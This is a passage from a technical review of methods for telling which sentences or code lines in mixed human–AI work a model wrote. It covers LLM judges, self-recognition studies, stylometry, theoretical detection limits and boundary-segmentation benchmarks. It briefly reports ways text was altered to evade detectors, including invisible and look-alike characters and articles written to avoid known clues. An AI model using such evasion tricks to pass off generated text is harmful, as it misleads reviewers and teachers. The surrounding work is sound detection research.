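| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8 / 64 | 3.6 / 31 | 8.1 / 27 | 46.8 / 72 |

GPT-5.4 rarely flagged human writing as AI, but it missed most of the rewritten sentences. Claude Haiku caught more of them but also flagged nearly half the sentences in human abstracts. Results on mixed versions depended heavily on the type of text. When models had rewritten 40% of the sentences, F1 ranged from 0.72 for Gemini on essays to 0.07 for GPT-5.4 on reports. Even on those essays, Gemini missed 38% of the rewritten sentences.

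Part of the problem is that the models had to identify "AI-generated" sentences, but the ground truth counted any sentence that a model had revised, even if only lightly polished. A model that labeled a polished human sentence "human" was arguably right. This explanation is weaker for the final versions, where nine in ten sentences had been at least paraphrased and then polished. A better reason for caution is that all three models ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger models that reason for longer may do better.

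Models judging whole works have similar trouble. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on the clues their skilled readers used. At its best, GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones, but it caught only one of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written to avoid those clues. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Python and 100 Java functions, half of them written by ChatGPT. GPT-4 labeled 198 of the 200 functions as human-written.

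*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) had a model rate how likely it was that AI had written answers to two programming exercises. On the second exercise, ordinary AI answers averaged 91 and students' real answers averaged 73. The ratings separated the two groups fairly well (the reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85), but anyone who read the ratings as probabilities would suspect most honest students.

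Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that five models recognised their own solutions to programming problems little better than chance, if at all. They showed each model a set of solutions and asked whether it had written them. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model correctly identified its own solutions and how often it correctly rejected another model's. A model that always says "yes", always says "no" or guesses would score 50%. Across three collections of problems, the models scored between 49% and 58%.

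When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer, better-documented one. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but always picking the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on those pairs. Claude Haiku was right only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, so it usually claimed GPT-5's code as its own. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, descriptions and type annotations and replaced the local variable names, ten of the twelve results they re-tested fell to chance level, although a trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs.

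Studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own prose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models had some ability to recognise their own text, and another in which they chose whichever answer seemed best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged collections of 1,000 texts, 100 from each model, and Barkhordar and Thapa describe its results as near chance. These tests all used complete outputs, so a model looking for its own sentences in a person's draft would have less text to go on.

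A model's next-token predictions may still indicate whether it wrote a text, even when its answers do not. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of these predictions, which is low when a model assigns most of the probability to a few possible tokens. Entropy was consistently lower when a model read its own text than when it read another model's, and lowest when it had written the text in its default assistant persona. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's reply cannot measure this entropy.

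## How style identifies an author, and how much text that takes

Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits of writing or coding. It combines many small differences, most of them too slight for a reader to use. Researchers developed it to tell human authors apart, and it often succeeds on long texts, but reviewers of mixed work need it to succeed on a sentence or a few lines.

### From counts to an author

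A stylometric method starts by turning a text into numbers, called features. For prose, the classic features are the rates of function words such as "of", "which" and "but", which hold a sentence together but reveal little about its subject. In the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (revised September 2026), Wang (2023) says these words are practical to use because they are frequent enough for an analyst to estimate their rates and appear in almost every document. Another common choice is character n-grams, short runs of characters such as "ing" or "our", which capture spelling, word endings and punctuation.

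*Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) distinguishes lexical features of code (keywords, names and operators), syntactic ones (how a programmer builds statements and loops), structural ones (such as nesting depth) and semantic ones (such as the choice of algorithm). Syntactic features often come from an abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a statement fit inside one another. In the payments file, the tree for `total += round(p.amount, 2)` shows an assignment whose right side is a function call, with a field of `p` and a number inside the call. Software can count how often a programmer puts a call directly inside an assignment, and renaming `total` or changing the spacing doesn't affect that count.

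Burrows's Delta, a long-standing rule for comparing texts, rescales the rates of the most frequent words so that the most common ones don't dominate. It then averages the differences in these rates between the questioned text and each candidate's known writing, and picks the candidate with the smallest average. Other methods train a classifier on labelled samples, or train a neural network to place texts by the same author close together.

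An analyst who has writing samples from several candidates can ask which of them wrote a text, or, with samples from only one, whether that person did. A reviewer of a mixed code file might compare each segment with the programmer's earlier code and with code from a likely model. Without any samples, the reviewer can only compare a segment with the rest of the document. This can show that a passage doesn't fit, but not that a model wrote it, because if the model wrote nine paragraphs out of ten, the one that doesn't fit is the person's.

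Methods that identify authors by style work well with enough text. Wang cites a system that picked the right author out of 50 candidates more than 90% of the time, using a few thousand words of known writing from each. Another system ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 about 20% of the time.

But the counts also reflect topic, genre and occasion, which can make a method look better than it is. In one experiment that Wang describes, the accuracy of a classifier using three-character runs fell from 100% to 44.6% when the training and test texts swapped domains. Even function words can vary with the subject, as four out of ten common ones did in a Greek newspaper collection.

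Comparing a text with the wrong people's writing causes similar problems. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording. Another team built detectors for one standardised exam, using essays written for it, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. So a reviewer who can compare a segment with the same person's writing on the same subject can probably judge it much better than one using a general-purpose detector.

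### How much text the counts need

Suppose one writer uses "which" eight times per 1,000 words and another uses it four times. In a 1,000-word text, the difference will often show. In a 20-word sentence, the expected counts are 0.16 and 0.08, so most sentences by either writer won't contain the word. Its absence favours the second writer by odds of only about 1.08 to 1. Identifying the author therefore takes many such habits or a lot more text.

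Published estimates of how much text is needed to identify an author vary widely. Wang reports a study in which reliable attribution took about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and 2,500 for Latin prose. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. In *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014), a method based on which function words occur near one another gave acceptable results on texts of 1,000 to 3,000 words, but only with two to four candidates and 100,000 words of known writing from each. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (2019) reports that about 50 sentences were enough to distinguish eminent novelists almost perfectly, provided that at least three of their books were available for training.

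Newer methods need less text. In *GerAV*, Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 400,000 pairs of German texts to test whether software can tell if one person wrote both. Wang reports that F1 rises from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Errors are still frequent at 25 words, which is longer than many sentences.

Mixed work is easier to attribute in one respect, because there may be only two candidates, the person and the model. Wang cites a test in which the same features identified the right author about 80% of the time from two candidates and 11% of the time from 145.

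### Fragments by 106 programmers

Code offers some of the best evidence that very short pieces can carry a recognisable style. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) collected C++ files from GitHub that several people had worked on. They used git blame, which shows who last changed each line, to cut the files into runs of consecutive lines by one person. They wrapped each run in a dummy function so that software could build a syntax tree from it. Then they counted features of the tree and words in the code, and used these counts to train a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which votes for one programmer.

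The fragments averaged 4.9 lines. In a subset of 15 programmers, 54% of the fragments were a single line and another 17% were two lines. Among all 106 programmers, the random forest identified the right programmer for about 73% of fragments, compared with about 1% for random guessing. It misattributed 43% of the one-line fragments, and those mistakes made up more than half of its errors. Many of the fragments it got wrong contained only basic constructs that anyone might write.

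Accuracy rose sharply when the team grouped fragments from the same account and averaged the votes, reaching about 95% for pairs and 99% for groups of 15. Averaging works because the forest's mistakes differ from fragment to fragment. Stray votes may go to one wrong programmer on one fragment and a different one on the next, while votes for the real author recur.

When nobody knows which fragments belong together, an analyst can still use what Dauber and colleagues call a calibration curve. They grouped the fragments by the share of trees that voted for the top candidate, in steps of ten percentage points, and checked how often that candidate was the true author at each step. The answer was right nearly 90% of the time where at least 40% of the trees agreed, and nearly 95% of the time at 50% agreement. With 106 candidates, 40% of the votes is already a strong lead. An analyst can accept the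 answers above a threshold and leave the others undecided, but most fragments fell in the lower part of the range, so a strict threshold leaves many of them without an answer.

The threshold has to be higher if the real author may not be among the candidates. In a test where about 85% of the fragments came from outsiders, the team found the best balance for single fragments at 60% agreement. At that threshold, only 61% of the accepted answers were right, and it rejected more than half of the correct ones. A reviewer would face this problem if the code came from a model that the classifier wasn't trained on.

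These results don't transfer directly to mixed files. Git blame had already found the boundaries, and the 99% figure depends on knowing that 15 fragments share an author, which is what a reviewer of a mixed file is trying to find out. Some of the accuracy may also reflect what the code does, since fragments from one project can end up in both the training and the test data. The task was easier with only two programmers to choose between. Accuracy on single fragments averaged 92%, ranging from 77% to 97% depending on the pair, but it could be different for a programmer paired with a model.

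### Where one human writer takes over from another

The PAN workshops, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, test whether software can find the boundaries itself. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, define the task: "For a given text, identify all positions where the writing style changes." The systems get no other writing by the authors, so they must compare each part of the document with the rest. The task began in 2016. Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025), in *Team "better_call_claude"*, recount that the first systems did so badly on single sentences that the organisers switched to judgements about whole documents for a time, and later about paragraphs. The task returned to sentences in 2025.

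The 2025 documents combined comments from the discussion site Reddit. For 2026, the organisers switched to fan fiction, which reuses characters and settings from existing works. Each year had an easy set, where a change of topic often reveals a change of author, and medium and hard sets, where topic or style helps less.

In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on both years' data. One uses DeBERTa, a language model that represents text but doesn't generate it. Their own uses a version of the Mistral model that they trained to recognise authors across many kinds of writing. The table gives macro F1 scores, on which a program that never reported a change would get less than 0.5.

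| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| Mistral, one sentence on each side | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.992 | 0.682 | 0.740 |
| Mistral, with more neighbouring sentences | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| Both models, with more neighbouring sentences | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

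On the medium set, every system scored 0.14 to 0.19 lower in 2026 than in 2025. The real drop may be larger, because the 2025 scores come from the official test set, while the 2026 scores come from the validation set, which Sung and colleagues also used to choose their settings. The drop is surprising because the 2026 data had far more training sentences, and they were longer, averaging 27 to 30 words compared with 18 to 20.

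Sung and colleagues suspect that the 2025 systems had learned a shortcut. People replying on Reddit often open with "Exactly", "Yeah" or "Ah", so a system can spot a new author without recognising anyone's style. The scores on the hard set fit this explanation. The DeBERTa classifier's score fell by 0.09 on that set, while the score of the Mistral system, which was trained more on authors' styles, fell by only 0.02. Schmidt and colleagues had similar doubts about their own 2025 entry, which scored about 0.73 on the hard set. They attribute its success more to the order and distribution of sentences than to style. They also point out that there was little style to measure, since the median sentence had 15 words, more than 10% of the sentences were exact duplicates, and hundreds consisted only of punctuation.

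Conventions can leave even less room for style. Sung and colleagues built more test documents from several genres, and both models did worst on instructions, with F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.69, because everyone writes instructions in much the same way. Authors of routine code may well be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

All of these documents combine texts that people wrote separately. Sung and colleagues warn that such data doesn't reflect real collaboration, in which the writers want a cohesive text with smooth transitions. When a model continues someone's paragraph, the aim is also a smooth transition. But the model's style may differ from the person's more than two fan-fiction writers' styles differ from each other, so the PAN scores don't show whether human–AI boundaries are easier or harder to find.

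### Evidence adds up one token at a time

The effect of length follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer knew how probable each token would be if the model were writing, and how probable it would be if the person were. The log-likelihood ratio of a token is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is positive if the token points to the model and negative if it points to the person. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and a segment of $n$ tokens provides total evidence of

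$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i \mid \text{text before } x_i)}{P_{\text{human}}(x_i \mid \text{text before } x_i)}$$

Schnell explains that this total is the ideal score. A cruder one can lose information but can't add any. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds that the model wrote the segment by about 2.7. If the model did write it and its tokens contribute $d$ nats on average, the total will be around $n \times d$. The reviewer adds this to the logarithm of the odds before looking at the segment:

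$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + n \times d$$

In the payments file, the model wrote 40 of the 200 lines, so the odds that it wrote a randomly chosen line are 1:4, a probability of 20%. Suppose $d$ is 0.05 nats per token, a value invented for illustration. To reach odds of 99:1, the reviewer needs log 99 + log 4, or about 6 nats, which takes about 120 tokens, roughly 90 words of English. If a line has ten tokens, a two-line run provides only 1 nat, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.68 and the probability from 20% to about 40%. A five-line run would raise the probability to about 75%.

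These are averages, and individual segments will provide more or less. If the totals follow a bell curve, the same value of $d$ also determines how often even an ideal detector would be wrong:

| Tokens in the segment | Average evidence, in nats | Probability after average evidence, from 20% | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.76 | 61% |
| 20 | 1 | 40% | 0.84 | 45% |
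| 60 | 3 | 83% | 0.96 | 12% |
| 120 | 6 | 99% | 0.99 | 1.5% |

The ideal detector would also flag 45% of the person's 20-token segments if it caught 90% of the model's. If each token carried twice as much evidence, segments half as long would give the same result. A real detector will need more text than an ideal one with the same $d$, because it has to estimate both probabilities. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human writing, and a model's output changes with its version, its prompt and its settings.

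Some pairs of authors clearly differ by more than 0.05 nats a token. Dauber and colleagues' random forest classifier could often pick one programmer out of 106 from a single line, which takes several nats of evidence. Part of that evidence probably came from names and phrases specific to one programmer's project, which a model working in the same file would reuse.

### When the model continues someone else's text

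A model that fills a gap or continues a text has the person's work in front of it, and it tends to adopt what it finds there. Suppose that, in a new file, a model would call a loop variable `payment` 80% of the time and `p` 20% of the time, while the programmer has the opposite habit. If the model writes the loop, its choice of name provides 0.83 nats on average. Now suppose the file already uses `p` in every loop. The model writes `p` 95% of the time and the programmer 98%. The average evidence falls to 0.016 nats, about a fiftieth as much. (These figures are invented too.)

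The same thing happens with spelling, terminology, tone and the layout of comments. The text before the segment settles many choices that would otherwise distinguish the two authors, so their probabilities for the next token move closer together. A model that writes a whole file has to make those choices itself, and it repeats them throughout the file. If continuing someone's text lowers the average from 0.05 to 0.02 nats a token, moving the odds from 1:4 to 99:1 takes about 300 tokens instead of 120.

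Models can pick up an author's measurable habits. Wang describes a classifier that correctly attributed 96.6% of held-out French literary texts. Its accuracy fell to 66.4% on models' imitations of the same authors, so it still matched most imitations to the author being imitated. Imitation was those models' task, and an ordinary code completion may copy less of the programmer's style. Some of the model's own habits can also survive, such as adding a comment where the programmer never would. How much evidence of authorship remains has to be measured on actual mixed work, and it will differ between a model that extends a text and one that edits it.

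### A limit on every detector, and a reply to it

In 2023, two teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether detection is possible. Both used total variation (TV), a measure of how much two sources differ. It ranges from 0, when both sources are equally likely to produce any given text, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

For example, imagine that only three lines could fill a gap in a file. The person would write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. TV is half the sum of the differences, so here it is 0.2. If either author is equally likely, Schnell gives the lowest possible error rate as

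$$\frac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

That is 40% in this case. A better algorithm can't lower it, because the person and the model often write the same line.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a similar limit on AUROC. Wherever a detector sets its cutoff, its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Over all possible cutoffs, this gives

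$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an area under the ROC curve above 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The limit is a theorem, but the team's conclusion that detection will get harder also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. They tested this assumption on four sizes of GPT-2. There are too many possible texts to count, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. TV fell as the models grew, but this is weak evidence about current chat models, which developers train to write in a particular manner. The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study, voting together, misjudged only one of 300 articles, so by the same theorem the TV between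 those human and AI articles must have been close to 1.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit applies to a single sample, and that a detector can often have more. If TV is 0.1 for one sentence, AUROC can't exceed about 0.6. But TV for a set of independent sentences from the same source approaches 1 exponentially as the set grows. To reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ when one sentence has a TV of $\delta$, the required number of sentences grows in proportion to

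$$\frac{1}{\delta^2} \log \frac{1}{1 - \epsilon}$$

For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.95, this expression comes to about 300, though the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor. The number is higher when sentences depend on one another, as they do in a paragraph. In the team's test on GPT-2 text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

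Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, because one describes what a given amount of text can reveal and the other describes what more text can add. He notes that more text never makes an ideal detector worse, but that its error approaches zero only under further assumptions. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that every sentence comes from the same source.

That assumption suits their main example, a Twitter account run by either a person or a bot, because an investigator can keep collecting posts. But a reviewer who wants to know who wrote the sixth sentence of a report can't collect more of that sentence, and the sentences around it help only if they have the same author, which the reviewer doesn't know. In the texts that Dycke and colleagues recorded, authorship switched about every 19 words. That is about 25 tokens, or little more than 1 nat at the rate in the example.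 Even in the PAN documents, where neighbouring sentences often shared an author, adding more of them improved the Mistral system's scores by at most 0.025.

A reviewer could instead pool the evidence from all the suspicious lines in a file, much as Dauber and colleagues pooled fragments from one account. This might show that a model wrote some of the lines, but not which ones. Pooling works best when the author changes only once. If a person writes the first five paragraphs of a report and a model writes the last five, the reviewer has plenty of text from each, and only the sentences near the boundary are hard to attribute.

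## Finding where the author changes in prose

Neighbouring sentences help to identify an author only if the same person or model wrote them, so methods for mixed prose have to detect where the author changes as well as identify who wrote each part. Their reported accuracy depends heavily on how researchers built the test texts and what they counted as correct.

### The first methods

In *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*, Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023) took essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, removed some sentences and had ChatGPT fill the gaps. This gave them 17,136 mixed essays, each with one, two or three boundaries between human and AI text.

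Their method uses a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained that model on groups of three sentences, two from one kind of author and one from the other, so that sentences by the same kind of author would have closer embeddings. To test a gap between two sentences, the method averages the embeddings of the few sentences before it, does the same for the few after it, and measures the distance between the two averages. It proposes the three gaps with the largest distances as boundaries.

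Averaging more sentences helps only if they share an author. The best number of sentences to average on each side of a possible boundary was four for essays with one boundary, two for essays with two boundaries, and one for essays with three.

Because the method always proposes three boundaries, its F1 on an essay with one boundary can't exceed

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{3 + 1} = 0.5$$

It scored 0.486 on these essays, which means its three proposals included the real boundary about 97% of the time. The figure was 87% on essays answering a question it hadn't seen in training. Picking three gaps between sentences at random would find the boundary about 26% of the time, since a typical essay had only 13 sentences. A reviewer would still have to work out which of the three proposals was real.

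*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024) describes a competition in which one task used texts that a person had begun and a model had finished. Teams had to find the word where the model took over, and their score was the average distance, in words, between the predicted and true positions. The winning system, described in Qu and Meng's *TM-TREK at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), combined several models that can process long texts. It labelled every token as human or AI and used the labels to locate the change.

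Token labels tend to switch back and forth between "human" and "AI". If one token in the middle of a person's sentence is mislabelled "AI", the labels imply two boundaries that don't exist. Some systems smooth the labels with a conditional random field (CRF), which scores whole sequences of labels and learns how plausible each change of label is. Suppose a token scores 1 point higher as "AI" than as "human", the tokens around it score higher as "human", and each change of label subtracts 3 points. Labelling that token "AI" would add 1 point but subtract 6 for the two changes, so the CRF labels it "human".

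SeqXGPT, a detector from 2023, uses probabilities instead of embeddings. It records the log-probabilities that open language models assign to successive words (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*). It then treats these numbers like a sound wave and uses a neural network to look for patterns in them.

### Choosing all the model's sentences together

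Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025), in *PaLD*, start from a detector that gives a text a score $T$, which is higher for AI text. They divide the sentences of a mixed text into two groups, join the sentences in each group into a new text and compare the scores:

$$f(S) = T(\text{sentences in } S) - T(\text{all the other sentences})$$

PaLD tries every possible group of sentences $S$ and labels as AI the group whose score exceeds the score of the remaining sentences by the most. If $S$ contains exactly the model's sentences, its score should be high and the score of the rest low. Putting a sentence in the wrong group should bring the two scores closer together. The sentences in $S$ don't have to be next to each other, so PaLD can pool evidence from different parts of a text without knowing where the author changes.

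The number of groups grows quickly with the number of sentences. A text of 10 sentences has 1,022 groups, which took about 30 seconds to check, and a text of 20 would have more than a million. A shortcut that adds one sentence at a time is much faster but less accurate.

PaLD was tested on short stories and Yelp reviews in which GPT-4o had replaced some of the sentences. It labelled 83% of the sentences in stories and 80% of those in reviews correctly, while the best method that judged each sentence separately got 65% and 62% right. But PaLD labelled every sentence in a text correctly only about 25% of the time. It also assumes that every text is mixed, so it labels at least one sentence as AI even when a person wrote the whole text. A reviewer would have to establish that a text is mixed before using PaLD.

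### One passage, step by step

*Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical technique for finding where a series of measurements shifts to a new level. In the example below, an analyst wrote the first three sentences and a model wrote the last three. The scores are invented, and higher ones suggest a model. The last two columns show how strongly the method favours a boundary after each sentence, first weighting all sentences equally and then giving longer ones more weight.

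| Sentence | Words | Score | Equal weights | Weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We went through all 400 travel claims from last year. | 10 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Most were fine. | 3 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| About thirty had no receipt, and nine of those came from one office. | 13 | 0.1 | 0.37 | **1.95** |
| These findings highlight the importance of consistent documentation across the organisation. | 11 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
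| A clear approval process would help. | 6 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.53 |
| Regular training can further support staff in submitting complete and accurate claims. | 12 | 0.9 | – | – |

A detector that flagged every sentence scoring above 0.5 would flag the second, fourth and sixth. It would misclassify two sentences and report five boundaries instead of one.

The change-point method compares everything before a possible boundary with everything after it:

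$$W = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}} \times |\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of words on the two sides, and $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are the average scores, weighted by sentence length. The boundary after the third sentence has 26 words on one side and 29 on the other, with averages of 0.23 and 0.76. This gives 3.70 × 0.53, or about 1.95, the highest value in the passage. If all sentences are weighted equally, the unreliable score of "Most were fine" has more influence, and two wrong boundaries score slightly higher than the true one.

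The full procedure also searches random stretches of the text so it can find more than one boundary. It stops when no value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, it would find only the true boundary here. It then scores each part as a whole and labels the higher-scoring part as AI.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how precisely any method can locate a boundary from such scores. Suppose that the scores become steadier in proportion to sentence length. Then the distance between the estimated and true boundaries, in tokens, can be on the order of

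$$\frac{\log N}{(\mu_m - \mu_h)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences and $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ are the average scores of the model's and the person's sentences. If the gap between these averages halves, the uncertain stretch becomes four times as long. Finding the boundary at all also requires enough text on both sides of it.

They tested the method on human texts that models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 had partly rewritten, each with one boundary between human and AI writing. Their measure, WindowDiff, slides a window along the text and counts how often the window contains the wrong number of predicted boundaries, so a perfect score is zero.

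| Method | WikiQA answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change points, weighted | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Asking the model that did the rewriting | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TextTiling, which looks for changes of topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

TextTiling, in the last row, found no boundary in any of these texts, so its score is the baseline for reporting nothing. The change-point method was far better than this baseline on news but only slightly better on stories. Judging each sentence separately was much worse than the baseline on stories, because it produced about 12 false boundaries per story. PaLD, which the team ran only on WikiQA, scored 0.49. It can pick out scattered sentences, which is a disadvantage when the author changes only once.

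### Labels for single words

*HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a test that labels each word as human or AI. Four models paraphrased passages in 11,200 news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The texts averaged about 3,900 words, with four paraphrased passages each. A word in a paraphrased passage counts as AI unless the same word, in the same form, appeared in the original passage. This rule credits the person for wording that survived, but it would also count a model's newly written "the" as human if the original passage contained that word. For sentence labels, every sentence in a paraphrased passage counts as AI.

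They then trained DeBERTa, a model also used in the PAN tests, to label each word, and labeled each sentence by a majority vote of its words. It reached a macro F1 of 0.83 on words and 0.97 on sentences. SeqXGPT scored 0.51 and 0.67, compared with 0.43 and 0.50 for random labels. Detectors based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, so they did no better than chance on words or sentences.

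Some of these detectors still gave a reasonable estimate of the share of words in a text that were AI-written. One that used only log-probabilities was off by 11 percentage points on average, although it ranked individual words no better than chance. DeBERTa was off by less than two points. A plausible percentage in a detector's report is therefore no evidence that the report highlights the right words.

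### Why one detector can earn very different scores

Suppose a person wrote the first 200 words of a text and a model wrote the last 100. Three detectors make different mistakes:

| Detector's answer | F1 on AI words | F1 on exact boundaries | F1 on boundaries, allowing 10 words either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boundary, but four words flagged far back in the person's part | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
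| Boundary eight words late | 0.96 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Correct boundary, but human and AI labels swapped | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four stray words barely change the word score, but they greatly lower the boundary scores because they add two false boundaries. A boundary placed eight words late gets no credit on the exact measure but full credit on the tolerant one. Neither boundary measure accounts for which side the model wrote. The tolerant measure is probably the most useful for a reviewer who will read around each boundary anyway, provided that the labels are also right.

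*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) combined DeBERTa with a CRF and another layer that reads the text in both directions. On the student essays that Zeng, Sha and colleagues built, the system labelled 98.7% of tokens correctly but had a boundary F1 of 0.81. This F1 isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the system scored 0.695 on essays with one boundary, which is above the maximum for a method that always proposes three. On the SemEval texts, which begin with human writing and switch to a model's, its average error was 8.5 words, compared with 15.7 for Qu and Meng's system. The whole gain depended on adjustments to training, without which its error was 19.9 words.

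The gap is wider still for the detector that Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) present in *DAMASHA*, which scored 0.98 on tokens. For whole passages, they counted a predicted AI passage as matching a real one if the two shared at least half of the tokens found in either. By that measure, the detector found only 44% of the AI passages, and only 40% of the passages it flagged matched a real one.

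The paper says a shift of one or two tokens is enough to make a passage count as wrong. This can't be the main reason passages were missed, because a prediction that misses two tokens of a 100-token passage still has an overlap of 0.98. Lowering the required overlap from 0.9 to 0.3 only raised the share of passages found from 37% to 46%, so most of the missed passages had an overlap below 0.3. The paper also reports 82% for what appears to be the same measure at 0.5, where the figure should fall between 37% and 46%, so its passage results are hard to interpret.

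The ranking of detectors also changed with the measure. One version of the DAMASHA detector scored higher than another on tokens (0.96 compared with 0.93), but fewer of the passages it flagged matched a real AI passage at the 0.5 threshold (32% compared with 38%).

### Altered text and highlighted clues

The main purpose of *DAMASHA* was to test detectors on text altered to avoid detection. Teja and colleagues assembled about 96,000 mixed texts and made six altered copies of each, with misspellings, look-alike characters, invisible characters, changed punctuation, swapped capitals, or all of these together. Their detector weights each token using stylistic measures such as predictability, punctuation and vocabulary variety.

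On unaltered texts, the detector found 47% of the AI passages at the loosest overlap setting, 0.3. On texts with one kind of alteration, it found between 31% and 36%, and the share of flagged passages that were correct fell from 43% to between 23% and 29%. Training on altered text helped only partly with unfamiliar alterations. A version trained only on texts that combined the alterations found 33% of the AI passages in texts with just one of them.

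Highlighting tokens by weight can also show a reader which words influenced the detector. The share of passages found fell from 47% to 33% when the team masked the most heavily weighted tenth of the tokens, but barely changed when they masked the least weighted tenth. So the highlights reflect what the detector relies on, whether or not its answer is right.

Two people then assessed 500 samples. They rated the highlights 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and their decisions took 8.7 seconds with them and 21.4 without. Their ratings agreed well, but the study didn't measure how often they identified the author correctly. They may have decided faster because the highlights helped them see real clues, or because they accepted the detector's answer without much checking.

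### What the test texts leave out

In most of these tests, researchers removed or selected part of a human text and had a model fill it in or rewrite it. This takes little effort and gives exact labels. *Robust and Fine-Grained Detection of AI Generated Texts* (2025) describes a set of more than 2.4 million mixed texts, while CoAuthor, a collection of real writing sessions, has only 1,445. But the artificial texts are often much tidier than real ones.

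A detector designed for a single boundary can't represent a text with many. Dycke and colleagues make this limit explicit by defining boundary-level detection for a fixed number of boundaries, placed to match the true history of the text as closely as possible. If 24 passages of equal length alternated between a person and a model, even the best single boundary would mislabel 11 of them. Their recorded texts have about that many passages.

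In a 2024 study, Zeng and colleagues tested detectors on text from real writing sessions. They used CoAuthor, a dataset in which 63 writers could ask GPT-3 for suggestions, accept or reject them, and edit the ones they accepted. The detectors had to label each sentence as human, AI or a collaboration. The researchers scored them with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

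The best realistic result was 0.40, from a version of DeBERTa that judged each sentence separately. The same classifier reached only 0.52 when the team gave it every true boundary, so finding the boundaries is only part of the problem. Nearly half the texts had an average segment length of three sentences or fewer, which leaves little evidence about who wrote each segment. The writers had also picked suggestions they liked from several alternatives, and the team suspects this made the accepted sentences more like human writing.

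Grouping sentences before classifying them gave worse results in texts with short segments, because the groups often mixed authors. It gave a small advantage in texts whose segments averaged more than six sentences. A reviewer who knows from the assignment or the software that the author probably changed only once could therefore choose a method that groups sentences. Otherwise, the reviewer has to guess which method to use.

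New subjects and models can also reduce accuracy. Lei and colleagues trained the classifier behind PaLD on stories and then tested it on other kinds of text, with either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the AI sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences that PaLD labelled correctly. Random guessing would get about 50%.

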